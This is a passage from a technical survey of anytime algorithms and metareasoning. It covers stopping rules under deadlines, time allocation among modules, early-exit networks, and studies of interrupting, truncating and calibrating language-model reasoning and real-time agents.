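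*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997; online version 2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action at a later time. Horvitz and Seiver apply this measure to accident victims awaiting transport to a trauma centre. A patient who is badly hurt but stable may lose less by waiting than one with a less obvious injury who is bleeding internally. The calculation is harder when nobody knows when the bleeding began. If the harm accelerates, the effect of another ten minutes' delay depends on how long the patient has already been bleeding, so the system has to average over the possible starting times.

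### Stopping times for different kinds of deadline

Horvitz and Seiver distinguish three common forms of time pressure: urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay; a deadline, where there is little or no loss until a certain time; and an uncertain deadline, where the system has only a probability distribution over when the deadline will come. Each leads to a different stopping time for the same algorithm. For example, an algorithm might have the performance profile Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = 1 per second.

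Suppose first that delay costs a constant c = 0.1 per second. The net value is 1 − e^(−λt) − ct. Quality improves at a rate of λe^(−λt), and the system should stop when this rate has fallen to c, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/c) ≈ 2.3 seconds.

The expected quality is then 0.90, and subtracting a delay penalty of 0.23 leaves a net value of 0.67. Stopping after 1 second would give 0.53, and stopping after 5 seconds would give 0.49. If c is greater than λ, the penalty grows faster than the expected quality from the start, so the system should act immediately.

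If the deadline is known and delay does no other harm, the system should run until just enough time remains to deliver the answer. If the deadline is at 5 seconds and delivery takes 0.5 seconds, it should stop at 4.5 seconds, with an expected quality of 0.989. In practice, delivery times vary, so the system needs a safety margin. Stopping at 4 seconds instead reduces the expected quality by only 0.007, while missing the deadline loses all of it. The extra half-second is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a missed deadline in as few as one run in a hundred.

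A deadline that can strike at random calls for an earlier stop. Let it arrive at a constant rate of h = 0.1 per second, so that the average wait is 10 seconds, and suppose that the system loses any answer it has not delivered by then. The probability that the deadline has not yet struck at time t is e^(−ht), so the expected value of delivering at that time is (1 − e^(−λt))e^(−ht). This is the same function as in the intensive-care example, with h in place of k. The system should commit to its answer at

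t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ/h) ≈ 2.4 seconds.

Even with the best stopping time, 2.4 seconds, the expected value is only 0.72. In 21% of runs the deadline arrives before then, and the system delivers nothing.

An interruptible algorithm avoids this loss if the system can always collect its current answer when the deadline arrives. The system then has no reason to commit early, because waiting carries no penalty and the answer keeps improving. The expected quality at the moment of interruption is λ/(λ + h), or 0.91. The gain from 0.72 to 0.91 depends on the collection step as much as on the algorithm. If a separate process must fetch the answer and send it to a motor, and the deadline can cut off that process too, the system faces the original problem again.

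### Monitoring a computation while it runs

These stopping times are based on average performance, and individual runs can be much better or worse. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call a running time chosen in advance a fixed allocation. A fixed allocation works well if the algorithm improves at a predictable rate and the effect of delay on the result's value is known. Otherwise, they recommend checking the algorithm's progress repeatedly and deciding each time whether to continue.

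In the example with a constant penalty for delay, suppose that the shortfall from perfect quality always shrinks at the same proportional rate, λ. At current quality q, further computing then adds quality at a rate of λ(1 − q). The system should stop when this rate falls to c, which happens at q = 0.9. A lucky run that reaches 0.9 after one second should stop there instead of continuing to 2.3 seconds. A run that is still at 0.3 after 2.3 seconds should continue for about 1.9 seconds more.

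One-step lookahead is a simple way to decide when to stop. At each check, the system compares the utility of acting now with the expected utility of running for one more step and then acting. This requires only one prediction per check. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal when the check takes negligible time, the expected improvement from another step never increases as quality rises, and the utility lost to the delay of each further step never decreases. Many anytime algorithms have diminishing returns, as the second condition requires.

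However, one-step lookahead can stop too soon if an algorithm makes little progress before a large improvement. Suppose an answer has quality 0.40, each second of delay reduces its value by 0.05, and the deadline is 3 seconds away. The first second is mostly preparation and raises quality to 0.42. In each later second, the algorithm has a 50% chance of jumping to its maximum quality of 0.90 and otherwise stays at 0.42. One-step lookahead stops immediately because acting now is worth 0.40, while acting a second later is worth 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37.

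Hansen and Zilberstein instead compute the best decision with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last moment at which the algorithm could run. Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting on an answer of quality q at time t. The value of being in this position is

V(q, t) = max{U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt)},

where Δt is one time step and Pr(q′ | q, Δt) comes from the algorithm's dynamic performance profile. The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing and making the best decision at every later step.

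In the example, an answer at 3 seconds is worth 0.75 if its quality is 0.90 and 0.27 if it is 0.42. The system should stop as soon as it reaches 0.90. The remaining decisions are as follows:

| Time | Quality | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 1 s | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.655 |
| 0 s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.655 |

The system should therefore continue at the start, which gives an expected value of 0.655 instead of 0.40. With m levels of quality and n time steps, the calculation takes on the order of m² × n operations, or about 40,000 for 20 levels and 100 steps. The designer can do it in advance and store the results in a table, so the running system only has to look up the decision for its current quality and time.

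Checking can itself take time, for example if the system has to simulate a plan to see how good it is. If each check carries a fixed penalty, Hansen and Zilberstein's method determines how long to run the algorithm and whether to check the result or stop at the end of that period. In the example, checking after one second is pointless because the quality is certain to be 0.42. Checking after two seconds could save the final second, which carries a penalty of 0.05, in half of all runs. The check is therefore worth 0.025, and if its penalty is larger than that, the system should run for the full three seconds without checking.

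The stored policy is optimal only if current quality contains all the relevant information about future progress, and often it does not. For example, the length of a travelling-salesman tour is a poor guide to how much the algorithm can still shorten it. Hansen and Zilberstein discuss measuring quality by an error bound instead, which works if the algorithm can compute a useful one.

Horvitz and Rutledge observed several faults in the one-step lookahead that Protos used. Sometimes the estimated value of computation fell to zero or below and later became positive again, so the program could have stopped too soon. In other cases it stayed positive for several steps while the patient's expected utility kept falling. Protos could even compute for longer when delay was more harmful, because the threshold for treatment moved with the converging probability bounds and stayed between them. These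 problems led Horvitz and Rutledge to experiment with looking two or more steps ahead.

Monitoring is also useful for tasks that may not finish. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, treat the decision to continue or abandon such a task as a similar sequence of choices. If a task has little chance of meeting its deadline, abandoning it early saves the resources it would otherwise use.

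In *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, Ruml and Do object to separating the stopping rule from the algorithm. A separate rule needs extensive data from earlier runs, which may not resemble the current problem, and it cannot influence where the algorithm searches. Their alternative, BUGSY, estimates the cost of the best path through each option and the time needed to find that path, then explores the option with the best combination of the two. The user specifies how much search time a given reduction in path cost is worth.

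Ruml and Do compared BUGSY with ARA*, the repairing search described earlier, on maps of 2,000 by 1,200 cells. They used hindsight to choose the best possible stopping time for ARA*, which no real system could do. On one type of map, where saving one step of the path was worth 50 milliseconds of searching, BUGSY scored 97 out of 100 and ARA* scored 25. On another type, where saving a step was worth 5 milliseconds, ARA* scored 99 and BUGSY scored 96. The first result shows that even with a perfect stopping rule, a system can lose a lot if it spends its time searching the wrong paths.

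### Dividing time between modules

Many systems contain several anytime algorithms that share a deadline. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the example of an automated repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then plans a treatment. Let the two modules have the profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁x) and 1 − e^(−λ₂y), where x and y are their running times and x + y = t. If the quality of the output is the sum of the two, the best division gives both modules the same rate of improvement at the moment they stop. Otherwise, moving a little time from one to the other would help. Solving for x gives

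x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t)/(λ₁ + λ₂).

Suppose diagnosis improves at λ₁ = 1 per second and treatment planning at λ₂ = 0.1. With 10 seconds available, the system should spend about 3 on diagnosis and 7 on treatment planning, for a total quality of 1.45 out of 2. An even split would give 1.39. If less than 2.3 seconds is available, the formula gives a negative time for treatment planning, so the system should spend all the time on diagnosis.

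That last result depends heavily on the assumption that the qualities of diagnosis and treatment add up, but a repair system that makes a good diagnosis and applies no treatment repairs nothing. If the output quality were the product of the two, a system with 2 seconds should spend about 0.8 seconds on diagnosis and 1.2 on treatment. The designer has to know how errors in one module affect the next, which a conditional performance profile records.

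Finding the best division of time becomes much harder with many modules. Zilberstein reports a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the system. He avoids this difficulty with local allocation, in which the designer finds the best division of time among the parts of one module, treats that module as a single algorithm with its own performance profile, and then moves up to the next level.

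Local allocation is efficient and gives the best overall result under three conditions:

- No two modules share the result of the same computation.
- Better input to a module always gives better output.
- The number of inputs to each module has a fixed limit.

Zilberstein considers the first condition the most restrictive. For example, a robot's route planner and its obstacle detector may use the same processed camera image. Time spent on the image improves both, so the designer cannot optimise one branch without considering the other. For such systems he offers approximate methods, which are efficient but do not guarantee the best division of computing time.

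Dividing computing time among problems is hard even when the problems are separate and the gain from working on each is perfectly predictable. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must plan truck routes in three cities by 5 am. It has a default route for each fleet and can save money by improving any of them. The best use of the 5 hours is to spend 3 on the first city and 2 on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With 6 hours, the company should spend them all on the third city, for a saving of 4. It therefore can't get the best 6-hour plan by adding an hour to the 5-hour plan.

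Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is also NP-complete. It is easy if every performance profile has diminishing returns, since the company can then give each small slice of time to whichever city gains most from it. But they note that many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement, and some improve quickly again after switching to a new method. For example, a travelling-salesman program that has run out of useful swaps of two links may find improvements by swapping three at a time. Slow stretches followed by faster improvement also make one-step lookahead stop too soon.

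Deciding which of several actions to evaluate first, as the digging robot must, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if each action needs at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. No fast general method can therefore find the best use of computing time unless that very large class of problems also turns out to be easy. This is a worst-case result, and an exhaustive search is still practical for three digging sites.

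### The regress objection

Deciding how long to compute also takes time. A system could spend time deciding how much time to spend on that decision, then how much to spend on this new decision, and so on without end. Under a hard deadline, it might run out of time before starting on the actual problem. Even one such decision can take long enough to matter. Horvitz and Rutledge warn that calculating the value of computation exactly can take a significant part of the time needed to solve the problem itself.

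One option is to do the metareasoning in advance. With Hansen and Zilberstein's policy, the designer computes a table before the system runs, and looking up a decision during the run takes almost no time. However, the table covers only the situations that the designer foresaw. If the algorithm improves more slowly than its performance profile predicts, the stored policy will still give a decision at every step, but that decision may be wrong.

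The other reply is to put a fixed limit on metareasoning. Horvitz acknowledged in 1987 that designers would have to set such limits by experiment or rule of thumb, because the analysis would otherwise never end. Protos limited its metareasoning by looking only one step ahead and treating every probability between its two bounds as equally likely. It counted the short time this took as part of the loss from continuing to compute.

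*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* considers how a system should divide its time between planning its computation and carrying it out, and includes a constant term for the resources used in making that division. Suppose a system has 2 seconds and a method with λ = 1 per second, for an expected quality of 0.86. If half a second of metareasoning finds a method that improves twice as fast, the remaining 1.5 seconds give 0.95. If the metareasoning takes 1.2 seconds, the system reaches only 0.80 and would have done better to start with the original method at once. In this example, metareasoning improves the result only if it takes less than 1 second.

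Neither reply guarantees that the system spends the ideal amount of time on metareasoning, and the complexity results suggest that no practical method could in general. But a system can benefit from metareasoning without spending the ideal amount of time on it. Bounded optimality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, compares whole programs by their results, so the comparison includes the effect of time spent on metareasoning. A crude stopping rule is worth including if the program does better with it than without it, which a designer can test by running both versions on the same problems.

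## Neural networks and language models that are cut off early

Neural networks and language models normally have no answer until they finish, but engineers have adapted both to answer early. They add extra outputs to image networks, and they usually cut off a language model's reasoning trace and ask for an answer.

### Early-exit networks

A neural network for images passes a picture through a series of layers, and a prediction head turns the output of the last layer into an answer. An early-exit network also has heads at intermediate layers. If time runs out after 10 of 20 layers, the last head reached can still produce an answer. Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, trace the idea to BranchyNet, a 2016 network.

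Kuhse and colleagues added early exits to YOLO, a family of fast networks that find objects such as pedestrians in images. YOLO works at three resolutions because objects differ in size. The original layout processes the resolutions one after another, so the first exit that uses all three comes about a third of the way through the network, and an exit that leaves one out performs much worse. So the researchers also tried a "transposed" layout, in which the resolutions form parallel branches and the first exit needs only a quick downscaling step for each.

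On a standard set of photographs, the small version of the original network had a final detection score of 51.3 out of 100. The final score fell to 49.8 with 15 exit points and to 47.0 in the transposed layout. But the transposed network had the higher average score over its running time, 36.1 compared with 34.8, because it gave better answers early. For the medium-sized network, the original layout has the higher average in the published table, although the text describes the transposed one as the best.

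A simpler approach is to run a small network, then a larger one, and keep the latest finished answer, much like the doubling schedule for contract algorithms. In a test on batches of 128 images, AnytimeYOLO reached the same quality in half the time.

The extra heads also take time to run. In the small network, the layers take about 10 milliseconds and each head takes 1.4. If the system has a grace period after the signal to stop, it can run a single head then. If it must answer immediately, it has to run every head along the way and discard most of the results. Six heads would take about 8 milliseconds, nearly as long as the layers themselves.

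Graphics processors cause another problem, because a program normally queues all the layers at once and cannot cancel them. Kuhse and colleagues split the network into pieces so that the program could check for a stop signal between them. With a grace period, this slowed the network by about 3% in the software framework TorchScript and by 82% in TensorRT, a framework that normally optimises the network as a whole. With three exits and no grace period, the network took about 40% longer in TorchScript and 2.6 times as long in TensorRT. In that TensorRT case, a network that normally finishes in 10 milliseconds would take 26, so the exits would help only if the deadline came within the first 10 milliseconds.

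### Measuring a language model's performance profile

A language model generates its reasoning trace in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, measured performance profiles by cutting finished traces at set numbers of tokens. For mathematics and science questions, they kept the first 200, 300 and so on up to 1,600 tokens of each trace and asked the model to answer from that part alone. The average accuracy at each length gives one point on the profile. For trip planning, they scored each plan by the share of requirements it met.

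*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives a profile of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and several compressed versions of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 mathematics problems. In the last column, the model could reason for up to 32,000 tokens without being forced to answer.

| Version | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k, unforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
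| Uncompressed | 74.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Compressed (QAT-h2) | 40.2 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 42.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| Compressed (Q2_K) | 41.4 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 27.8 |

The uncompressed model improves throughout, mostly in the first 1,000 tokens. The QAT-h2 version peaks at 4,000 tokens and then gets worse. Q2_K loses over 13 points when it isn't forced to answer, probably because many of its traces never reach an answer, so cutting off such a model can raise its accuracy.

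An unfinished trace needs to be treated separately from a wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) divides traces into right, wrong and unfinished to predict how a model will perform at different token budgets. At 4,096 tokens, its prediction for the average chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts was only 1.9 percentage points too low.

Zhang and colleagues summarize a profile in a single number, the Anytime Index. If the budgets are b₁, …, b_T and Q*_t is the best score reached at any budget up to b_t, the index is

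Σ ½(Q*_t + Q*_(t+1))(b_(t+1) − b_t) / [(b_T − b₁) Q_max],

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1 and Q_max is the best score of any method in the comparison. This is the area under the curve of best scores, as a share of the largest possible area. A model that reaches a good score early has a high index.

However, the index does not show any later decline. Suppose a model scores 0.3 at 200 tokens, 0.6 at 400 and 0.4 at 600, and Q_max is 0.6. The index counts the last score as 0.6 and comes to 0.88, while the actual scores would give 0.79. Such a decline occurred on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 22.7% across all budgets but only 16.5% at the largest. A system that takes the model's answer at the deadline gets the lower score. To avoid this, the designer would have to measure the profile first and have the system keep the answer from the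 budget that does best.

### Hard stops and leaked reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how models respond to interruptions from outside. Their main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Further tests covered larger and smaller models from the same families, as well as two other families, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-3-Nano. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and programming (LiveCodeBench). GPT-OSS took over six minutes on average for a programming problem, long enough that a user might well want to interrupt it.

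For each problem, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning trace. They then cut the trace after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length and had the model continue from there. In a "hard interrupt", they closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer. In a stricter version, they also inserted the start of the answer in the required format.

Accuracy mostly rose when the models were cut off later, as it should in an anytime algorithm. The main exception was Magistral, which sometimes did slightly better when interrupted than when it finished. When Wu and colleagues regrouped the competition results by absolute length, they found that most of the loss from early cuts was on problems of medium difficulty. Early cuts made little difference on problems that needed short traces or on those with the longest traces, which the models often got wrong anyway.

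On competition and programming problems, however, the models sometimes continued reasoning in their final answers after an early hard interrupt, which made the answers up to ten times longer than usual. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". In programming tasks, the leaked reasoning often appeared in code comments. One program contained pages of comments in which the model tried out conditions for whether a road was essential, found that they failed and started again.

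Because of leakage, the number of reasoning tokens can be a poor guide to how soon an answer will arrive. Suppose a full trace has 10,000 tokens and the answer normally takes 500. Cutting the trace at 30% should reduce the total from 10,500 tokens to 3,500. If the answer becomes ten times longer, the total is 8,000, so the interruption saves 2,500 tokens instead of the expected 7,000.

Forcing the model to begin its answer immediately made its output in mathematics shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming because the model could still reason in code comments. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave an answer and then went on reasoning. When asked for someone's age, it first answered 12, then worked through the problem and answered 24. A system that acts on the first answer would have used 12.

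### Instructions to hurry

A "soft interrupt" is a request to finish quickly that still lets the model continue reasoning. Wu and colleagues inserted a message into the reasoning trace that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, worded as if the model had written it. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally produced shorter output, while Magistral's output changed little. When the message came 90% of the way through the trace, the output was sometimes longer than without it, because the model used tokens addressing the request.

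This did little harm to accuracy on easy problems. On competition and programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mainly because the models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and count it when the model stops reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining token limit. At the 30% cut, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic.

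In one case, GPT-OSS had to find the chance of winning a lottery's grand prize, given that the player had won some prize. Before the interruption, it had done the hard part of the problem, correctly finding that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize. The probability is therefore 1/115. After the request to hurry, it copied these counts correctly but simplified their ratio to 1/105.

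On competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of runs when the message came at the 30% point and in 5% when it came at the 90% point. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than GPT-OSS-20B in the paper's comparison, 53% against 31%. In one test, prompting Qwen3-8B to reason in brief notes, a method called Chain of Draft, raised its panic rate on competition problems from 3.8% to 13.1%.

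Asking a model to hurry therefore seems a poor way to meet a hard deadline. It does not guarantee when the answer will arrive, and on difficult problems it can remove reasoning that the model had time to do. If the deadline is known, it may be safer to let the model reason normally and stop it early enough to leave time for the answer, including any leakage.

These results may not carry over to the leading commercial models, whose providers do not let outside researchers interrupt and edit the reasoning. Wu and colleagues instead turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its reasoning as part of its answer. The model showed the same kinds of failure, but turning off its internal reasoning made it much weaker than usual, so the test is weak evidence of how often the failures would occur in normal use.

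### New information during reasoning

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models to correct the problem statement. They altered each task, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original. In one programming task, the altered version said that a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y. The model needed the update to get the right answer.

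Updates that changed the problem while a model was reasoning caused the largest losses in the study. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning trace, even though the models had no time limit. About 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt", in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the original problem. GPT-OSS did this much less than the other models. To check whether the models were simply remembering published answers to the original problems, the researchers gave them the altered problems without updates. The models almost never produced the original answers.

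The problem disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems when the update was followed by a sentence, again in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. The sentence helped less on competition problems, and Qwen3 remained unreliable at programming. The model usually needed fewer tokens in total than restarting from scratch would have taken, so a system short of time has good reason to pass on late data in this way. But if the system adds the sentence to every incoming message, whether or not anyone has checked it, the model has less reason to question a faulty sensor reading or a malicious instruction.

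### Accepting an early answer

A system can also save time by stopping the model as soon as it has a good enough answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) built such a system for multiple-choice questions around Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They trained an additional component to estimate the probability of each answer from the question and any reasoning so far. The system therefore has an initial answer after 0.08 seconds, before any reasoning, and 71% of these answers are correct.

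The system next decides whether the question is worth reasoning about. If so, the model generates a trace, and the system checks the probabilities at selected points. It measures certainty as

q = 1 − H(p)/log K,

where K is the number of choices and H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If all choices are equally likely, q is 0, and if one choice has all the probability, q is 1. The system accepts the leading answer and stops the trace when q reaches 0.70. With four choices, the leading answer needs a probability of about 0.91 if the others share the rest equally.

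Zheng and Chen compared this system with a version that made the same checks but never stopped early. On 768 questions, early stopping reduced the mean time from 7.52 to 4.96 seconds and the number of correct answers from 654 to 652. The system stopped 369 traces early, and each matched the start of its full trace token for token, so the researchers could see exactly what continuing would have changed. Of the 25 wrong answers accepted early, further reasoning corrected only two.

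Without early stopping, the system spent about 33 more minutes on the 768 questions and got two more right, or roughly 16 minutes for each additional correct answer. In most applications, stopping early would be the better choice, but it might not be if a wrong answer could kill someone. The model that wasn't stopped early ran until it finished or reached 1,024 tokens. In a separate comparison without early stopping, raising that limit to 2,048 tokens increased accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1%, so longer reasoning might have corrected more of the 25 wrong answers.

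The choice of stopping test affects accuracy. Another method in the comparison stopped when ten successive trial answers agreed. On logic problems in which the model had to judge whether a statement followed from a set of facts, this method was right 41% of the time, compared with 58% for answering immediately. An answer that stays the same may be a mistake that the model has not yet corrected.

Checks also took time, as they do for older anytime algorithms. Zheng and Chen's system made 2.4 checks per question. A simpler schedule made 4.1 but was faster on average (4.55 seconds compared with 4.96) because it detected acceptable answers sooner. It also answered nine fewer questions correctly.

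### Training for good early answers

Designers of early-exit networks can train the exits directly. One method adds up the errors of all the exits at each training step, so the network learns features that are useful both early and late. Another trains a random selection of exits at each step. Kuhse and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two and chose the second because it needs less memory and computation. With both methods, they also used the network's final predictions to guide the earlier exits.

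Training the whole network before adding the exits favours the final answer over earlier ones. For the small transposed network with 15 exit points, 200 rounds of this training raised the final score from 47.0 to 47.6 but lowered the average over the running time from 36.1 to 35.5. The right balance depends on when interruptions usually come. Kuhse and colleagues' measure of quality can weight some moments more heavily than others, so a designer who knows when interruptions are likely can choose the network that does best at those times.

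Zheng and Chen used reasoning traces cut at 0, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens to train the component that reads answers. They also trained two small modules that decide whether to start reasoning and when to check for an answer, but left the language model unchanged. This training helps the system make better use of unfinished reasoning, but does not make the model reach useful conclusions sooner.

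Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself by showing each model, in its prompt, pairs of traces cut at the same length, one of which had led to a better answer. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's trip-planning score, averaged across budgets, from 37.9 to 76.7, but its average on competition mathematics fell slightly, from 43.9 to 41.7. Zhang and colleagues also suggest training models on such pairs. Wu and colleagues propose training on simulated interruptions, with penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt. Neither group tested its proposal.

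### Confidence in truncated answers

A truncated answer is more useful if it comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. The easiest way to get this estimate is to prompt the model for its confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct, the error is 0.20.

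In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut off models' reasoning traces at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The calibration of reasoning models improved steadily as the trace went on, so their stated confidence was less reliable for early answers than for later ones. Models not trained for long reasoning showed no significant improvement, and some got worse.

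In one example, a model gave the same correct answer, Cleisthenes, wherever its reasoning trace was cut off. Its confidence rose when it checked the answer, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Cutting the trace while the model was considering Pericles would have produced a correct answer with unusually low confidence.

The extreme case is a reasoning trace with no tokens. Qwen3-32B's non-thinking mode works by inserting an empty reasoning section. On trivia questions, the model's calibration error was 0.207 in this mode and 0.063 with reasoning. The 0.063 figure may be a copying error, because all the published results for the thinking mode match those of another model, QwQ. But in the study's other three model families, the reasoning models also had lower calibration errors on these questions than their ordinary counterparts.

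Some studies have found that more reasoning makes models overconfident. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how confident experts are in scientific statements. On climate statements, its estimates were 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a limit of 384 reasoning tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that going from low to high reasoning effort raised o3-mini's calibration error by 7 percentage points on questions it answered wrongly at every level of effort. Claude's error rose by 2 points.

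These results do not directly contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Both studies set the amount of reasoning in advance instead of cutting a trace short, and the Gemini test concerned the experts' confidence, not the model's confidence in its own answer. The o3-mini result covers only questions that the model always got wrong, where any increase in confidence makes calibration worse. It still shows the danger that longer reasoning can make a model more confident in wrong answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes an argument more consistent and so raises the model's stated confidence even when the conclusion is wrong.

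The wording of the question also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated after an answer estimates whether that answer is correct. A system that stops a model early needs the second kind. The first kind can be badly wrong partway through a long task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), AI agents halfway through their tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, still far above the success rate.

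A designer can correct for this by measuring calibration separately at each cut-off. If answers given with 90% confidence after 500 tokens are right only 60% of the time in tests, the system should treat them as 60% likely to be correct. Like a performance profile, this correction holds only for the model and kind of problem the designer tested.

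## Agents acting while the world keeps moving

In a changing environment, an agent can do worse by being slow, even before any deadline has passed. A busy road, unlike a mathematics problem, changes while the agent reasons about it. Many benchmarks for AI agents don't measure this effect because they pause the environment while the model computes.

### Acting on an old observation

An agent that observes the world at time t and takes time L to respond acts at t + L. It chooses its action based on the earlier state, but the action affects the later one. A benchmark that pauses the world while the agent responds makes the two states identical.

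Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a parcel from a conveyor belt moving at 0.5 metres per second, and its model takes two seconds to locate the parcel exactly. If the belt is paused during testing, the arm succeeds every time. If the belt is running, the parcel moves 1 metre before the model has located it. A crude model that responds in 0.1 seconds with an error of up to 10 cm would miss by at most 15 cm. The paused test therefore favours the slower model, even though it performs worse on a running belt.

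The robot can compensate by aiming ahead of the parcel, at x + vL, where x is the observed position, v is the speed of the belt and L is the delay. This works only if the belt's speed stays constant. If L is 2 seconds and the belt starts to accelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared just after the observation, the parcel will be ½ × 0.2 × 2² = 0.4 metres beyond the predicted point. Halving the delay reduces this error to 0.1 metres.

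Computer-vision researchers have already addressed this problem. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argues that the usual plots of accuracy against running time suit archived video but not live video, where the scene has changed by the time the algorithm finishes. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes a score that compares each output with the true state of the world when the output becomes available. A detector that takes longer than the interval between frames skips some frames and reports objects where they used to be, so its score can fall well below its ordinary accuracy.

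### Real-time games for language models

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, while avoiding obstacles and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner. Each game advances at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has finished reasoning. If the agent has no action ready for a step, the game applies a default action, which is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked.

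The games advance one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens (4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000), so the results do not depend on the hardware. On the model provider's own service, running time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token. At that rate, a step takes about three minutes at the fastest setting and about 25 at the slowest, far slower than a person would play.

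*Realtime-Bench* (2026) also uses a token clock, because scores based on real time depend on how fast a provider serves the model. However, a token clock doesn't account for small models generating tokens faster than large ones. It is better suited to comparing agent designs built on the same models, which is how Wen and colleagues use it.

One study compared three designs for game-playing agents. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step of the game. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which may reason for many steps before producing a sequence of actions. AgileThinker runs both models. Its planner reasons continuously from an earlier state of the game. Near the end of each step, its reactive process reads the latest state and the planner's unfinished reasoning and chooses an action, so the planner can influence the game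 before it finishes reasoning.

The table gives scores at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, where 1 is the best result in any run.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent fails when the environment changes quickly because it carries out plans for a situation that no longer exists. In one game of Snake, it crashed into a wall because the snake had moved forward while the agent was reasoning. The reactive agent has up-to-date information but does not look far ahead. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

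On Snake, AgileThinker lost to the planning agent at the slowest setting (0.83 to 0.96) and to the reactive agent at the fastest (0.42 to 0.48). Running two models also takes more computing, but AgileThinker kept most of its advantage over the other two designs when its two processes had to share limited capacity. Under that limit, it scored 0.72 on Freeway, 0.58 on Snake and 0.85 on Overcooked, while neither of the other designs exceeded 0.49 on any game.

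A simpler option is to cut off the planner's reasoning at every step and require an action. Wen and colleagues found that this averaged only 0.01, because truncated reasoning usually produced no useful move. The reactive process in AgileThinker also needs enough time to finish. It did best with about 5,000 tokens per step on Freeway and about 2,000 on the other two games, close to the most it would use without a limit.

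### Response time and the age of an action

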